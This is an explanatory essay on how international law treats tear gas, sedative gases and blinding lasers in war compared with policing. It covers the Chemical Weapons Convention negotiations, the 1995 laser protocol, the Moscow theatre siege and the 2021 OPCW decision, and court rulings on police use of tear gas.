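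From 1984 the United States proposed that the treaty exempt any non-lethal chemical that a party used for policing at home. Australia made a similar proposal in March 1992, with CN and CS among its examples. *What Policy for Disabling Chemicals?* (1992), an editorial in a bulletin on the negotiations, set out options ranging from police use only, through limited military uses like those in Ford's order, to total exemption. Under the American proposal, the chemicals a country's army could use in battle would have depended partly on what its police used at home. Police practice differs from country to country, so the parties would have had no common standard. Meselson added that biotechnology was likely to produce new disabling agents, which would make this problem worse.

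Michael Krepon, who ran a security research centre in Washington, told the same hearing that the Senate should keep the exception for riots, narrow the one for attacks screened by civilians and perhaps drop the one for convoys.

The negotiators settled the matter in June 1992, in the last week of talks, drawing on a proposal by twelve delegations. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), their chairman called riot control agents "a real problem". Police used them all over the world, but if armies could use them too, they might develop into a new generation of non-lethal weapons of war. Inspectors would then face "insurmountable problems" in telling real chemical weapons and chemical warfare units from non-lethal ones. The negotiators could agree because they shared the view that the treaty should ban any method of warfare that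 depends on the toxic properties of chemicals.

The chairman's note explains why tear gas should be banned in war but gives no comparable reason for allowing police to use it. He mentions police use as an existing practice that the treaty had to accommodate. Delegations did not have to defend the practice because no government wanted to end it.

### What the text allows

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, permanent harm or "temporary incapacitation" through its action on the body, which includes tear gas. Every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A separate article obliges each party "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare".

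The same canister can therefore be lawful police equipment or a chemical weapon, depending on how its owner intends to use it. Because the treaty also limits types and quantities, inspectors can check more than the owner's stated intent. *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, by Chayes, Meselson and Smith, gives the example of a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with tear gas. Police have no use for such shells, and training soldiers to work in gas would require only a few. The stockpile is therefore a chemical weapon even if nobody has fired a shell, and its owner must declare and destroy it.

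The United States read the text differently. Its ambassador to the negotiations, Stephen Ledogar, told the Senate in 1994 that riot control agents were not chemical weapons, although the treaty banned their use as a method of warfare. On that reading, a state could stockpile tear gas shells as long as it did not fire them in war. Chayes and colleagues make the stronger argument, because the definition of a toxic chemical plainly covers tear gas. The treaty also lists policing among the exceptions, which tear gas would not need if it fell outside the definition.

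A government fighting rebels could gas them and claim that it was only enforcing its criminal law. Chayes and colleagues therefore proposed that nothing should count as law enforcement if it would otherwise be a method of warfare. They would also treat gas used on civilians as a method of warfare if it served a specific military objective.

The other difficulty is that police can use tear gas in ways that fall outside the definition of a riot control agent, whose effects must "disappear within a short time following termination of exposure". A leading legal commentary on the treaty, by Walter Krutzsch and others, argues that police who release tear gas on people who cannot get away, for example inside a building, may cause lasting effects, and that the gas then legally becomes a chemical weapon. Researchers have documented at least six deaths since the 1950s from the tear gas CN in enclosed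 spaces, and police and guards have used tear gas indoors, particularly against prison riots.

On this reading the treaty protects the public as well as soldiers. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, so it applies in peace as well as in war, unlike the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Police tear gas falls within its scope and is allowed only under a conditional exception. The treaty also requires each state to declare which chemicals it holds for riot control, and 138 had declared such agents by the end of 2015. Some delegations had resisted even this requirement, while others had wanted states to declare toxicity data and types of munitions as well, which would have given inspectors more information.

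The negotiators' reports from 1984 to 1992 referred to domestic law enforcement, but in the final text "domestic" describes only riot control. This left room for police work abroad, for instance by an occupying army or by peacekeepers. The treaty defines neither "law enforcement" nor "method of warfare". According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Riot Control Agents* (Kastan, 2012), the negotiators left both terms undefined on purpose to win wider acceptance, particularly by the United States.

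The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997, on the Senate's condition that the president must not alter Ford's order. Longuet tests the order's four uses against the treaty by asking whether the gas is aimed at an opposing force. By this test, the treaty allows gas to control a riot by prisoners of war, because captured soldiers have left the fighting and guarding them is a kind of policing. It prohibits gassing fighters who hide behind civilians or using gas to keep enemy troops away from a downed aircrew. Gas may be used to protect a convoy if an angry crowd has blocked the road, but not if a paramilitary group has ambushed it. The Senate's condition does not change these results, because a state's own law does not excuse a breach of a treaty.

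The first test came four months later, on 28 August 1997, when American helicopters dropped tear gas on a crowd in the Bosnian town of Brčko during clashes between civilians and NATO-led peacekeepers. By Longuet's reasoning this was law enforcement, because the crowd was not an enemy force. But some governments were unsure whether policing abroad counted as law enforcement, and afterwards became reluctant to supply tear gas to peacekeeping partners.

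### Escalation, and whether it justifies the exception

The usual reason for banning tear gas in war but permitting it for policing is that tear gas in war can lead to worse gases. Verwey divided this danger into two kinds.

In one-sided escalation, the army that began with irritants goes on to use lethal gas. Using one chemical makes the next easier to use, particularly if the supposedly harmless one has already killed people. Italy in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan in China from 1937, Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s and Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s all used irritants first and then lethal gas.

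The pattern is striking, but it does not prove that the use of tear gas led to the use of lethal gas. An army that already plans to use lethal gas may well start with the mildest kind to see how the world reacts. Krepon pointed out that lethal gas did not follow in Vietnam, where the Americans used tear gas heavily for years, but he still gave the argument about escalation "great weight".

In two-sided escalation, troops under a cloud of gas cannot tell what it is, assume the worst and reply with the most lethal chemicals they have. As the political scientist Richard Price put it, "you're not going to sit around testing what kind of gas it is". Some historians think this happened at the start of the war, and that the French grenades of August 1914 helped persuade the German general staff to adopt gas. The Dutch army gave this risk of escalation as the reason for the ban in its 1993 manual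 on the law of war.

Defenders of the American position reply that soldiers can easily tell tear gas from a nerve agent, as Kastan reports. They add that the four uses are defensive and so unlikely to provoke retaliation. The first reply is doubtful, because soldiers under attack would have only minutes to decide, and a very high dose of tear gas can produce symptoms like those of a low dose of nerve agent. After an attack in the Syrian city of Homs in December 2012, American diplomats reported in a secret cable that the Syrian government had used a hallucinogenic chemical weapon. When the cable leaked three weeks later, the US government said the chemical had been a riot control agent.

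The treaty has reduced the danger of retaliation, because its parties must destroy the weapons they would retaliate with. The danger is therefore greatest from an enemy that has stayed outside the treaty or is cheating.

Neither kind of escalation is likely in policing. Police do not normally have bombers or artillery to escalate to nerve gas, and rioters have no chemical weapons to retaliate with. Longuet knows of no case in which state agents used a chemical weapon designed to kill outside an armed conflict. The risk of escalation therefore explains well why the ban is limited to war, but not why gassing a crowd is acceptable, because the argument concerns what armies might do to each other afterwards, not the effects on the people breathing the gas.

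In *The Problematic Legality of Tear Gas Under International Human Rights Law*, written for the University of Toronto's human rights programme, Williams, Fiorante and Wong (2020) attribute the exception for policing to "political expediency during treaty negotiations" and find little principled basis for it in human rights. They call for a complete ban because tear gas harms everyone nearby, whether peaceful or violent, healthy or sick. They argue that if armies may not use it because it affects fighters and civilians alike, the police should not use it either.

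The negotiating record shows that expediency explains why the policing exception is broad, but not why it exists. The negotiators left its main terms vague to bring in more states, but all the negotiating states already accepted police use, and the United States did not have to bargain for it. The chairman did not justify the wartime ban by harm to bystanders. The ban protects soldiers in a trench even when no civilians are nearby, so it must have some other basis.

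Giving police tear gas also has a human rights justification, though there is no sign that the negotiators relied on it. Tear gas is one of the alternatives to guns that the UN's *Basic Principles* call for, and the French police had originally wanted irritants for the same reason. This justification holds when the police would otherwise shoot, but not when they fire gas into a peaceful crowd they could have left alone. The treaty's term "law enforcement" does not distinguish between these cases, so the general rules on police force must.

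Critics on the other side think the ban on tear gas in war leads to more deaths. An article in the Small Wars Journal compared the battle of Hue in 1968, when American troops could use tear gas, with the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, when they could not. It concluded that the ban had pushed the military towards more lethal and less discriminate weapons. The two battles, 36 years apart, differed in much besides tear gas, and the 1973 study found that CS had not spared civilians in Vietnam. But a commander who has to clear a building with people in the cellar may reasonably ask why he may legally use explosives but not gas. The gas might help in his building and still make chemical war more likely elsewhere, though nobody has measured how much more likely.

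## Blinding lasers and the limits of the 1995 ban

Armies were already using expanding bullets and tear gas when states banned them in war, and police kept or later acquired both. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them in large numbers. This ban also leaves out policing, so police could have adopted the lasers. No police force is known to have done so, although police and coast guards do have lasers that temporarily dazzle people.

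### Weapons close to production

Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and mark targets for other weapons. By the early 1990s, some were also developing lasers to attack the enemy's sights, sensors and eyes. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Human Rights Watch, 1995) named eight countries with reported programmes, including the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. The United States had spent more than $400 million, by some estimates, without fully fielding any system. It sent two types, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them.

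The American programme closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would fire from an M16 rifle. The Army described it as a way to find and disable enemy optics, but also said it could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet. On 31 August 1995 the government ordered fifty prototypes, as part of a plan to buy about 2,500 at $85,000 to $100,000 each. That spring the Chinese company Norinco had shown a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. The laser's sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major use.

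Lasers may have injured soldiers' eyes before the 1995 ban. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) relates the ICRC's account of an American soldier in the Kuwaiti desert in 1991. He was holding a rangefinder to his left eye when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and immediately lost his sight. American military intelligence also thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war.

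### The argument over blinding soldiers

Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference in 1986 to declare that lasers aimed at people were illegal. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who followed the negotiations from the inside, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At the last one, officials from 22 countries disagreed over whether existing law banned the weapons, but most wanted a specific treaty.

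Opponents of a treaty argued that a blinded soldier was at least alive, and that many other war wounds were just as bad. Human Rights Watch replied that about half of those wounded in modern wars return to duty within fifty days, but a soldier blinded by a laser never recovers. It also doubted that the lasers would save lives, because troops would probably shoot a blinded enemy.

Campaigners also faced resistance from many officials who readily accepted limits that protected civilians, but not limits on what an army could do to enemy soldiers in battle. Blinding lasers were accurate and did not kill, so the usual humanitarian objections to a weapon did not apply. In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The World Medical Association and organisations of blind people and veterans joined the call for a ban.

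The United States was the only country to oppose a protocol at the preparatory talks of January 1995. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits" (Laser Focus World, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes, and in July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September, the day after the order for the fifty prototypes, Perry announced a ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and said he supported a treaty.

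Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had chosen these words to protect its existing programmes. But on 5 October, during the treaty conference in Vienna, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the rifle-mounted laser programme. Norinco also appears to have withdrawn its product.

### What the protocol bans

The conference adopted the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) on 13 October as the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The protocol has four short articles.

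Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. France understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let an army keep any blinding laser that had a second purpose. Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC insisted that the text settle the matter, so the ban covers a weapon if blinding is its only combat function or one of several. The ban depends on what the weapon's makers designed it to do, which may differ from what it can do.

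The same article forbids parties to transfer these weapons to any state or "non-State entity". Austria pressed for this because a party might otherwise sell the lasers to a country outside the treaty. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. A party may therefore make and store blinding lasers.

Article 2 covers all other lasers. An earlier draft would have banned turning any laser on people's eyes "as a method of warfare". Britain and the United States feared that soldiers whose rangefinders blinded someone by accident could face war crimes charges. The United States also refused the phrase "method of warfare", which had caused it problems in the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier. The final text instead requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness,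 including training their troops.

Article 3 excludes blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. A laser aimed at binoculars does not damage them, but the lenses concentrate the beam in the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that an army could not call such blinding incidental, because it would be direct and deliberate. But Article 1 protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, so the main ban may not cover someone using binoculars.

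Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to visual acuity below 20/200 "measured using both eyes". Someone with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 200 feet. Professor Marshall, a specialist in laser eye injuries, told delegates that this scale measures blur and suits cataracts better than lasers, which destroy parts of the retina. The delegates kept it because no other scale was internationally recognized. Because the definition uses both eyes, a laser that destroyed one eye and spared the other might not count as blinding. The soldier in Kuwait was looking through an instrument, and with only one eye, so he could have fallen outside the ban on two grounds.

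### Why the ban stops at armed conflict

Austria proposed that the protocol apply "in all circumstances including armed conflict and times of peace", which would have covered the police. Seven states favoured applying it in all circumstances, and three wanted it to cover wars between and within states. China suggested copying whatever scope the conference agreed for its new rules on landmines, which delegates expected to include civil wars but not peacetime. The others accepted this.

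The landmine talks then broke down for other reasons, leaving no agreed wording to copy, so the delegates adopted the laser protocol without a scope article. The protocol therefore fell under the general scope clause of the CCW, which covered only wars between states and certain wars of national liberation. The delegates had left out policing as part of the compromise, but civil wars were omitted only because of the timing.

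States corrected the accident in December 2001 by extending the convention and its existing protocols to conflicts within a state. The United States proposed the change and no state opposed it, according to Maresca (2002), *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. The amendment took effect on 18 May 2004, according to the UN's published text, *Amendment to Article 1 of the Convention* (2001). Under the amendment, the convention does not apply to "riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence" and similar disturbances, because these are not armed conflicts. The amendment also protects each government's right to maintain law and order by "all legitimate means". Later protocols may set a different scope, and the states now discussing autonomous weapons have that option too.

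The protocol is less clear about when the ban on transfers applies. Read literally, the scope clause limits the whole protocol to armed conflict. But governments sell most weapons in peacetime, so a ban on sales that applied only during a war would achieve little of what Austria wanted. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Doswald-Beck hoped that the protocol would also keep the lasers from terrorists and criminals. If the transfer ban does apply in peacetime, a party may not sell a blinding laser to a foreign police force, though an exporter might argue that a police laser has no "combat function". The protocol does not stop a government from building one for its own police.

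The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. According to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC said then that states had outlawed a weapon before it was deployed on the battlefield for the first time since 1868. The parties recorded the need for a total prohibition in 1995 and again in 2001, but they have not negotiated one.

### Dazzling lasers

A dazzling laser, or dazzler, floods the eye with bright light so that a person cannot see properly for a while. The protocol does not ban it, because its makers do not design it to blind permanently. Whether it does lasting harm depends on its power and on distance, because the beam spreads out as it travels:

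E = 4P ÷ π(φR)²

Here E is the power reaching each square metre, P the power of the laser in watts, φ the angle at which the beam widens, in radians, and R the distance in metres. The formula ignores the small width of the beam as it leaves the device. Suppose a 0.2-watt laser's beam widens by one metre per kilometre, so φ is 0.001. At 200 metres the beam is 20 centimetres wide and delivers about 6 watts per square metre. At 20 metres it is 2 centimetres wide and delivers about 640. The usual safety limit for a quarter-second exposure to visible laser light is about 25 watts per square metre, so the same device is safe for a brief glance at 200 metres but far over the limit at 20.

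Doswald-Beck concluded that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a closer one. Experts disagreed in 1995 about whether anyone could build a laser that only dazzled. Her conclusion does not hold for very weak lasers, which can dazzle at night without injuring anyone, but it is a reasonable warning about lasers strong enough to work at long range.

The UN's human rights office gives police detailed advice on dazzlers in its *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020). Police use dazzlers mainly against people in moving vehicles, and some models work at several kilometres. The office accepts that they may help as an alternative to guns in high-risk operations, such as counterterrorism. It says police should use them to stop vehicles only in exceptional cases, because a dazzled driver may crash and there may be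 safer ways to stop a car. Even if the beam misses the driver's eyes, dirt on the windscreen can scatter it and hide the road. The office also says dazzlers should have a safeguard against blinding, such as lower power, a rangefinder or an automatic cut-off.

The office also lists lasers designed to blind permanently among the weapons that police should not use at all, and says that they are widely considered to violate human rights law. It cites the 1995 protocol as its authority, although the protocol does not apply to policing. The guidance is not binding, but it shows UN officials treating a wartime ban as evidence of what human rights law requires in peacetime.

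Most of the public evidence on eye injuries comes from lasers that civilians have pointed at police. The Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI, 2022) tells its officers that hand-held lasers are unlikely to damage the eye and that the best treatment for a dazzled colleague is reassurance. In 2020, after protests in Portland, Oregon, an American official told the Senate that federal officers had suffered 113 eye injuries and that all had so far recovered. This evidence is more reassuring about the protesters' lasers than about lasers in general. Many devices sold as low-power are stronger than labelled, according to a 2013 Optics.org report, *‘Non-lethal’ lasers not always as specified*.

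The Philippine Coast Guard said that a Chinese coast guard ship used a laser to temporarily blind the crew of a Philippine coast guard vessel on 6 February 2023 (Radio Free Asia, *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser*, 2023). If that was a peacetime confrontation between law enforcement vessels, the protocol, including its duty to take precautions, did not apply.

### Why police have not adopted blinding lasers

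Longuet lists only tear gas and expanding bullets as weapons that police use but armies may not. Blinding lasers are missing because police do not use them, so the list could grow if a police force bought one.

One explanation for police restraint is the UN's *Basic Principles* of 1990, which require officers to minimise injury. That would rule out blinding a rioter, but it less clearly rules out blinding a gunman whom the police could lawfully shoot. In war, Human Rights Watch could answer the argument "better blind than dead" by pointing out that soldiers would probably go on to shoot the blinded man. Police are not allowed to shoot him once he has stopped being a threat, so the case for blinding him is stronger in policing than in war. The principles also call for alternatives to guns, and they have not stopped police from using expanding bullets.

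Stigma probably contributed, since the campaign made deliberate blinding look barbaric and the UN guidance applied that judgement to policing. But dum-dum bullets also had a terrible reputation, and police forces adopted expanding bullets anyway.

Lack of demand better explains why police do not use blinding lasers. An army gains if an enemy soldier never returns to the fight, but police need only stop a suspect long enough to arrest him. If attacking his sight would achieve that, a dazzler, which impairs vision temporarily, would be enough, and permanent blindness would serve no further purpose. Expanding bullets are different because police want the greater damage they do.

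Supply also matters. Tear gas manufacturers sought police customers, but the laser programmes ended before a comparable industry developed, and the transfer ban discouraged exports. This may have closed off a likely route into policing, because by 1995 American supporters of the weapons saw their main use in "special missions" such as counterterrorism and peacekeeping. Demand and supply are the most convincing explanations because they distinguish lasers from tear gas and expanding bullets. But no police force is known to have considered a blinding laser and rejected it, so the evidence doesn't show which of the two explains the absence of these weapons from policing.

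Powerful lasers are now reaching agencies that do police work, but as weapons against machines. According to lawmakers, the US military mistakenly used a laser to bring down a US border agency drone in February 2026, and aviation officials closed more airspace near Fort Hancock, Texas (Funk and Toropin 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). In August the military used a laser to shoot down three drug cartel drones over the Rio Grande Valley (Stone 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). The same month the US Coast Guard asked companies about high-energy lasers for use against drones and unmanned boats (Naval Today 2026, *US Coast Guard explores laser weapons against drones and USVs*).

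A beam that can destroy a drone can also injure the eyes of a pilot or bystander, either directly or by reflection. In an armed conflict, the protocol would require operators to take precautions against blinding that person. In law enforcement, the duty to protect bystanders comes only from human rights law and each country's own rules.

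## How the police exception for chemicals has held up since 2002

Governments have had to decide whether the wartime ban on chemical weapons should also apply to police. They have never had to decide this for blinding lasers, because no police force is known to have used one. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) lets police use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement" but does not define the term. Its members disagree about whether the term covers only tear gas and similar irritants or stronger chemicals too, according to a submission published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2024), which carries out the treaty. In October 2002, Russian security forces used one of those stronger chemicals on a theatre full of hostages.

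### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002 more than forty Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. They held over 900 people in the auditorium for three days, wired the building with explosives and placed eighteen suicide bombers among the hostages. They demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya.

Early on 26 October the security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium through the ventilation system. Within minutes the people controlling the explosives lost consciousness, and a special squad stormed the building and shot most of the suicide bombers as they lay unconscious. No bomb went off, and more than 730 hostages got out alive. But by the end of that year investigators had counted 129 dead hostages, a figure the European Court of Human Rights cites in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011). Of these, 102 died at the scene (three from gunshots),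 21 on the way to hospital and six in emergency rooms.

Russia never revealed the formula of the gas, which its government described as a compound with a "general narcotic action". Medics treated victims with naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

A sedative gas is much harder to use safely than tear gas because its safety margin is smaller. Suppose a sedative puts an average person to sleep at a dosage of 1 and kills an average person at 10. Gas from a ventilation system spreads unevenly, so people near the vents may breathe five times as much as people in the back row. If the police deliver enough to put the back row to sleep, the dosage near the vents is 5, which kills a frail hostage there who would die at half the average lethal dosage. If rescuers leave everyone in the hall twice as long, the dosage near the vents reaches 10, and half the people sitting there die. With the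 tear gas CS, whose lethal dosage is at least 2,500 times its effective dosage, a fivefold difference between seats would hardly matter.

The need for speed makes this worse because it pushes the police towards a higher concentration. A gas that works slowly gives a bomber time to press the button. Russia said it had calculated the dosage from an "average person's reaction", but in the theatre some hostages stayed awake and walked out while others died.

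### What the court decided

Sixty-four survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in December 2011. The judges accepted the decision to storm the building, finding that the authorities had good reason to think it was the lesser evil because the gunmen had explosives, had made demands Russia could not realistically meet and seemed ready to kill everyone.

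The survivors mainly argued that the gas was a lethal weapon and that the security forces had used it indiscriminately, on hostages and gunmen alike. The judges compared the siege with an earlier case in which the court had condemned Russia for bombing a Chechen village full of civilians. They said the gas was dangerous, even potentially lethal, but unlike a bomb it was not meant to kill. It left the hostages "a high chance of survival", which depended on how well the rescue went. The judges contrasted the hostages with the passengers of a hijacked aircraft that the air force shoots down, a practice Germany's Constitutional Court had refused to allow in 2006. The gas had also made an explosion less likely. They concluded that using it was not disproportionate and did not in itself violate the right to life.

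The rescue did violate it. Planners had prepared for bomb and bullet wounds, so they reinforced the hospitals mostly with surgeons, not toxicologists. Nobody seems to have told the medics about the gas until the evacuation was almost over, although the authorities had at least ninety minutes to do so. Most of the unconscious hostages lay in the gas-filled hall for more than an hour. Rescuers put many of them on their backs, where they could choke. City buses took victims to hospital, one with a single paramedic for 22 people in critical condition. One hospital received 213 victims in half an hour, while the hospital 20 metres from the theatre took considerably fewer than planned. About sixty of those who died showed no trace of treatment when they arrived. The court ordered Russia to pay the victims about €1.25 million, according to The Moscow Times (2011).

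The judgment leaves a government free to use a sedating gas again if it prepares the rescue properly, which is a weak safeguard. The judges relied on the hostages' chance of survival, yet they said they could not assess the dosage, and because Russia kept the formula secret they could not even establish which rules governed the gas. They excused the lack of clear regulations because the siege was exceptional, but exceptional cases are the ones in which a government is likely to use such a chemical.

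The judges applied human rights law, not the CWC, and did not decide whether the gas was a chemical weapon. They treated the assault as an operation to protect people from violence. If it had counted as part of the fighting in Chechnya, using the gas would have been a method of warfare, and therefore illegal however good the rescue was.

### How states narrowed the exception in 2021

The ICRC had been warning about these chemicals since 2003. According to the ICRC, quoted in Dando (2020), police should use no toxic chemicals as weapons except riot control agents. Germany and Switzerland declared in 2013 that their own laws already imposed this limit.

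According to *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021), Switzerland formally raised the subject at the OPCW in 2008, and Australia joined it as a leading advocate in 2014. For several years they circulated joint papers and invited other governments to sign, and 23 states had signed by the end of 2015. The 2018 paper (OPCW, 2018) argued that these chemicals could not be spread as an aerosol "in a completely safe manner" in police work.

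In 2018 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reported that chemicals acting on the central nervous system, such as the opioid fentanyl, do not meet the treaty's definition of a riot control agent, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation of the senses. It also said they can have a very low safety margin as aerosols, since the aerosol spreads unevenly, people respond differently and the police need it to work fast. The board saw no value in further technical discussion, which left the matter to governments.

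In October 2019 the United States, Australia, Switzerland and nineteen other states proposed that the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommend a decision for the annual conference of all members to adopt. The sponsors revised the draft repeatedly. When it came before the Council in March 2021, Russia moved to postpone it and lost by 27 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. The Council then recommended the text by 28 votes to 3, with China, Iran and Russia against and ten abstentions (OPCW, 2021).

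On 1 December 2021 the conference adopted it by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe voted against. Syria had also opposed the text but could not vote because the conference had suspended its rights that April. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa were among those that abstained.

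The rules require two-thirds of the members "present and voting", according to *OPCW* (Quinn, 2021), a summary of the session for a coalition of campaign groups. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the sponsors had 89%. If abstentions had counted, the sponsors would have needed 86 of 128 votes, one more than they received.

The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) relies on the Chemical Weapons Convention's existing condition that police chemicals must be of types and quantities that fit law enforcement. The conference of member states decided that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". A police force that stocks devices designed to spray a crowd or a building with fentanyl therefore holds chemical weapons, even in peacetime.

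The decision is narrow. It does not cover tear gas or the same chemicals given by other routes, such as injection, and it does not list banned substances. It is also explicitly based on the science at the time, and the conference asked the scientific board to keep the subject under review, so a government could argue for reopening the decision if someone developed a safer sedative.

The sponsors chose an "understanding" because an amendment could not have passed. Under the treaty, a single vote against blocks an amendment, and ten states voted against this text. Opponents said the sponsors were evading that rule. Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021), which China, Russia and Syria joined, argued that the treaty lets each state choose its own method of law enforcement, and that the decision amounted to an amendment, exceeded the conference's powers and had no legal effect.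 Pakistan, which abstained, complained at the Council stage of "yet another blow to the tradition of consensus" (Rathore, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shujjat Ali Rathore*, 2021).

Russia's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) set out the practical objections. The draft did not define chemicals acting on the central nervous system, and Russia said that almost any chemical affecting the body involves that system through the nerves. Russia warned that the text could disrupt medicine and industry, invite groundless accusations and threaten even the use of CS, which police also spread as an aerosol. It called the choice of police methods a "strictly internal affair of each State". It also accused Western countries of working on similar weapons, citing a Pennsylvania State University study that assessed 32 sedatives and other drugs as possible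 "non-lethal" weapons. The United States has said since 2013 that it does not develop or hold such chemicals.

Most of these objections fail on the wording. The decision applies only to aerosols used for law enforcement, so it does not affect inhalers or anaesthetics, and it does not affect CS because CS is a riot control agent. The treaty does not need a list, because its general ban has always covered chemicals that its schedules do not name. The sovereignty argument fails because a state that joined the treaty has already accepted limits on the types of chemical its police may hold. The lack of a definition is a fairer complaint, because some chemicals will be hard to classify as either irritants or sedatives and the decision gives little guidance on them.

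The objection about legal effect is the strongest, and the sponsors partly conceded it. Switzerland told the conference that the decision created no new legal obligations, and South Korea said much the same. Yet in a press release issued the same day, *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021), the Swiss government told the public that members had voted for the practice to "be forbidden". Both statements can be true if the original treaty already prohibited these aerosols and the conference merely said so. But a government that reads the treaty differently, as Russia does, can say that the decision changed nothing for it. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision would have no "political and practical" consequences.

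The US State Department said it had long worried that some countries were hiding offensive weapons work behind the police exception, according to LatestLY (2021). A government caught filling aerosol devices with a sedative can no longer claim it was never told that these devices are not police equipment.

Three features of the CWC made this possible. The treaty applies in peacetime, so it already covered police chemicals, and members could narrow the exception without first extending the treaty. Its members meet every year and can decide by vote. It also has a standing board of scientists, whose findings gave the sponsors a reason to act that did not depend on blaming Russia for its use of a chemical in Moscow in 2002. The protocol on blinding lasers does not cover policing, so it has no police exception to narrow.

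### The harm from ordinary tear gas

The 2021 decision did not cover the chemicals police use most, such as tear gas. In August 2013, Egyptian police fired tear gas into a crowded prison van outside Abu Zaabal prison, near Cairo, and 37 detainees died. They had been locked inside for hours in the summer heat and could not get out.

The most thorough review of injuries is *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (2017), by Haar, Iacopino and colleagues. They searched for studies of people hurt by tear gas or pepper spray between 1990 and early 2015, and found 31, from 11 countries, covering 5,131 injured people. Two of these people died and 58 were permanently disabled. Of the 9,261 injuries, about three-quarters were minor and 8.7% were severe, needing professional treatment. Canisters and other projectiles caused 231 of the injuries, and 27% of those were severe, including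 head wounds and loss of sight. Large amounts of gas, long exposure and enclosed spaces made injuries worse.

These figures cannot show how risky it is to be gassed, because nobody knows how many people breathed the gas without being harmed. They also leave out deaths that no researcher wrote up. The 37 deaths in the Egyptian van fall within the review's dates, but they are not among the two deaths it counted.

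Some harm comes from the crowd's reaction. Russia's paper against the 2021 decision cited a case in which someone used pepper spray to stop a fight in a packed nightclub, and 19 people died in the rush to get out. The harm also depends on the quantity released. Some fifteen states and manufacturers were developing devices that produce high concentrations of riot control agents, according to *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, and police in some countries now drop tear gas from drones. The treaty's limit on "types and quantities" ought to apply to such equipment, but members have never agreed on the maximum quantity police may use.

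### Courts and the question of alternatives

With no such agreement, courts have set most of the limits on how police use tear gas, case by case. The European Court of Human Rights restricted its use in two rulings, without questioning tear gas itself. In *Ali Güneş v. Turkey* (2012), Istanbul police had sprayed a teacher in the face at a protest after they had already seized him. The court noted that the CWC permits tear gas for law enforcement, but held that nothing could justify using it on a person already under police control. In *Abdullah Yaşa and Others v. Turkey* (2013), a canister had struck a 13-year-old boy in the face, and the court held that police may not fire canisters straight at people.

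American judges have disagreed about how far to restrict police use of tear gas. On 12 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, a federal judge barred Seattle's police from using tear gas on peaceful demonstrators. He allowed it against violence only if other methods had failed and the police chief had decided there was no reasonable alternative. The city council then passed a complete ban on tear gas, pepper spray and similar weapons, but in late July another federal judge in Seattle blocked it before it took effect. In November 2025 a judge in Chicago restricted federal immigration agents' use of tear gas on protesters and journalists. Within two weeks an appeals court suspended the order, which it considered too broad.

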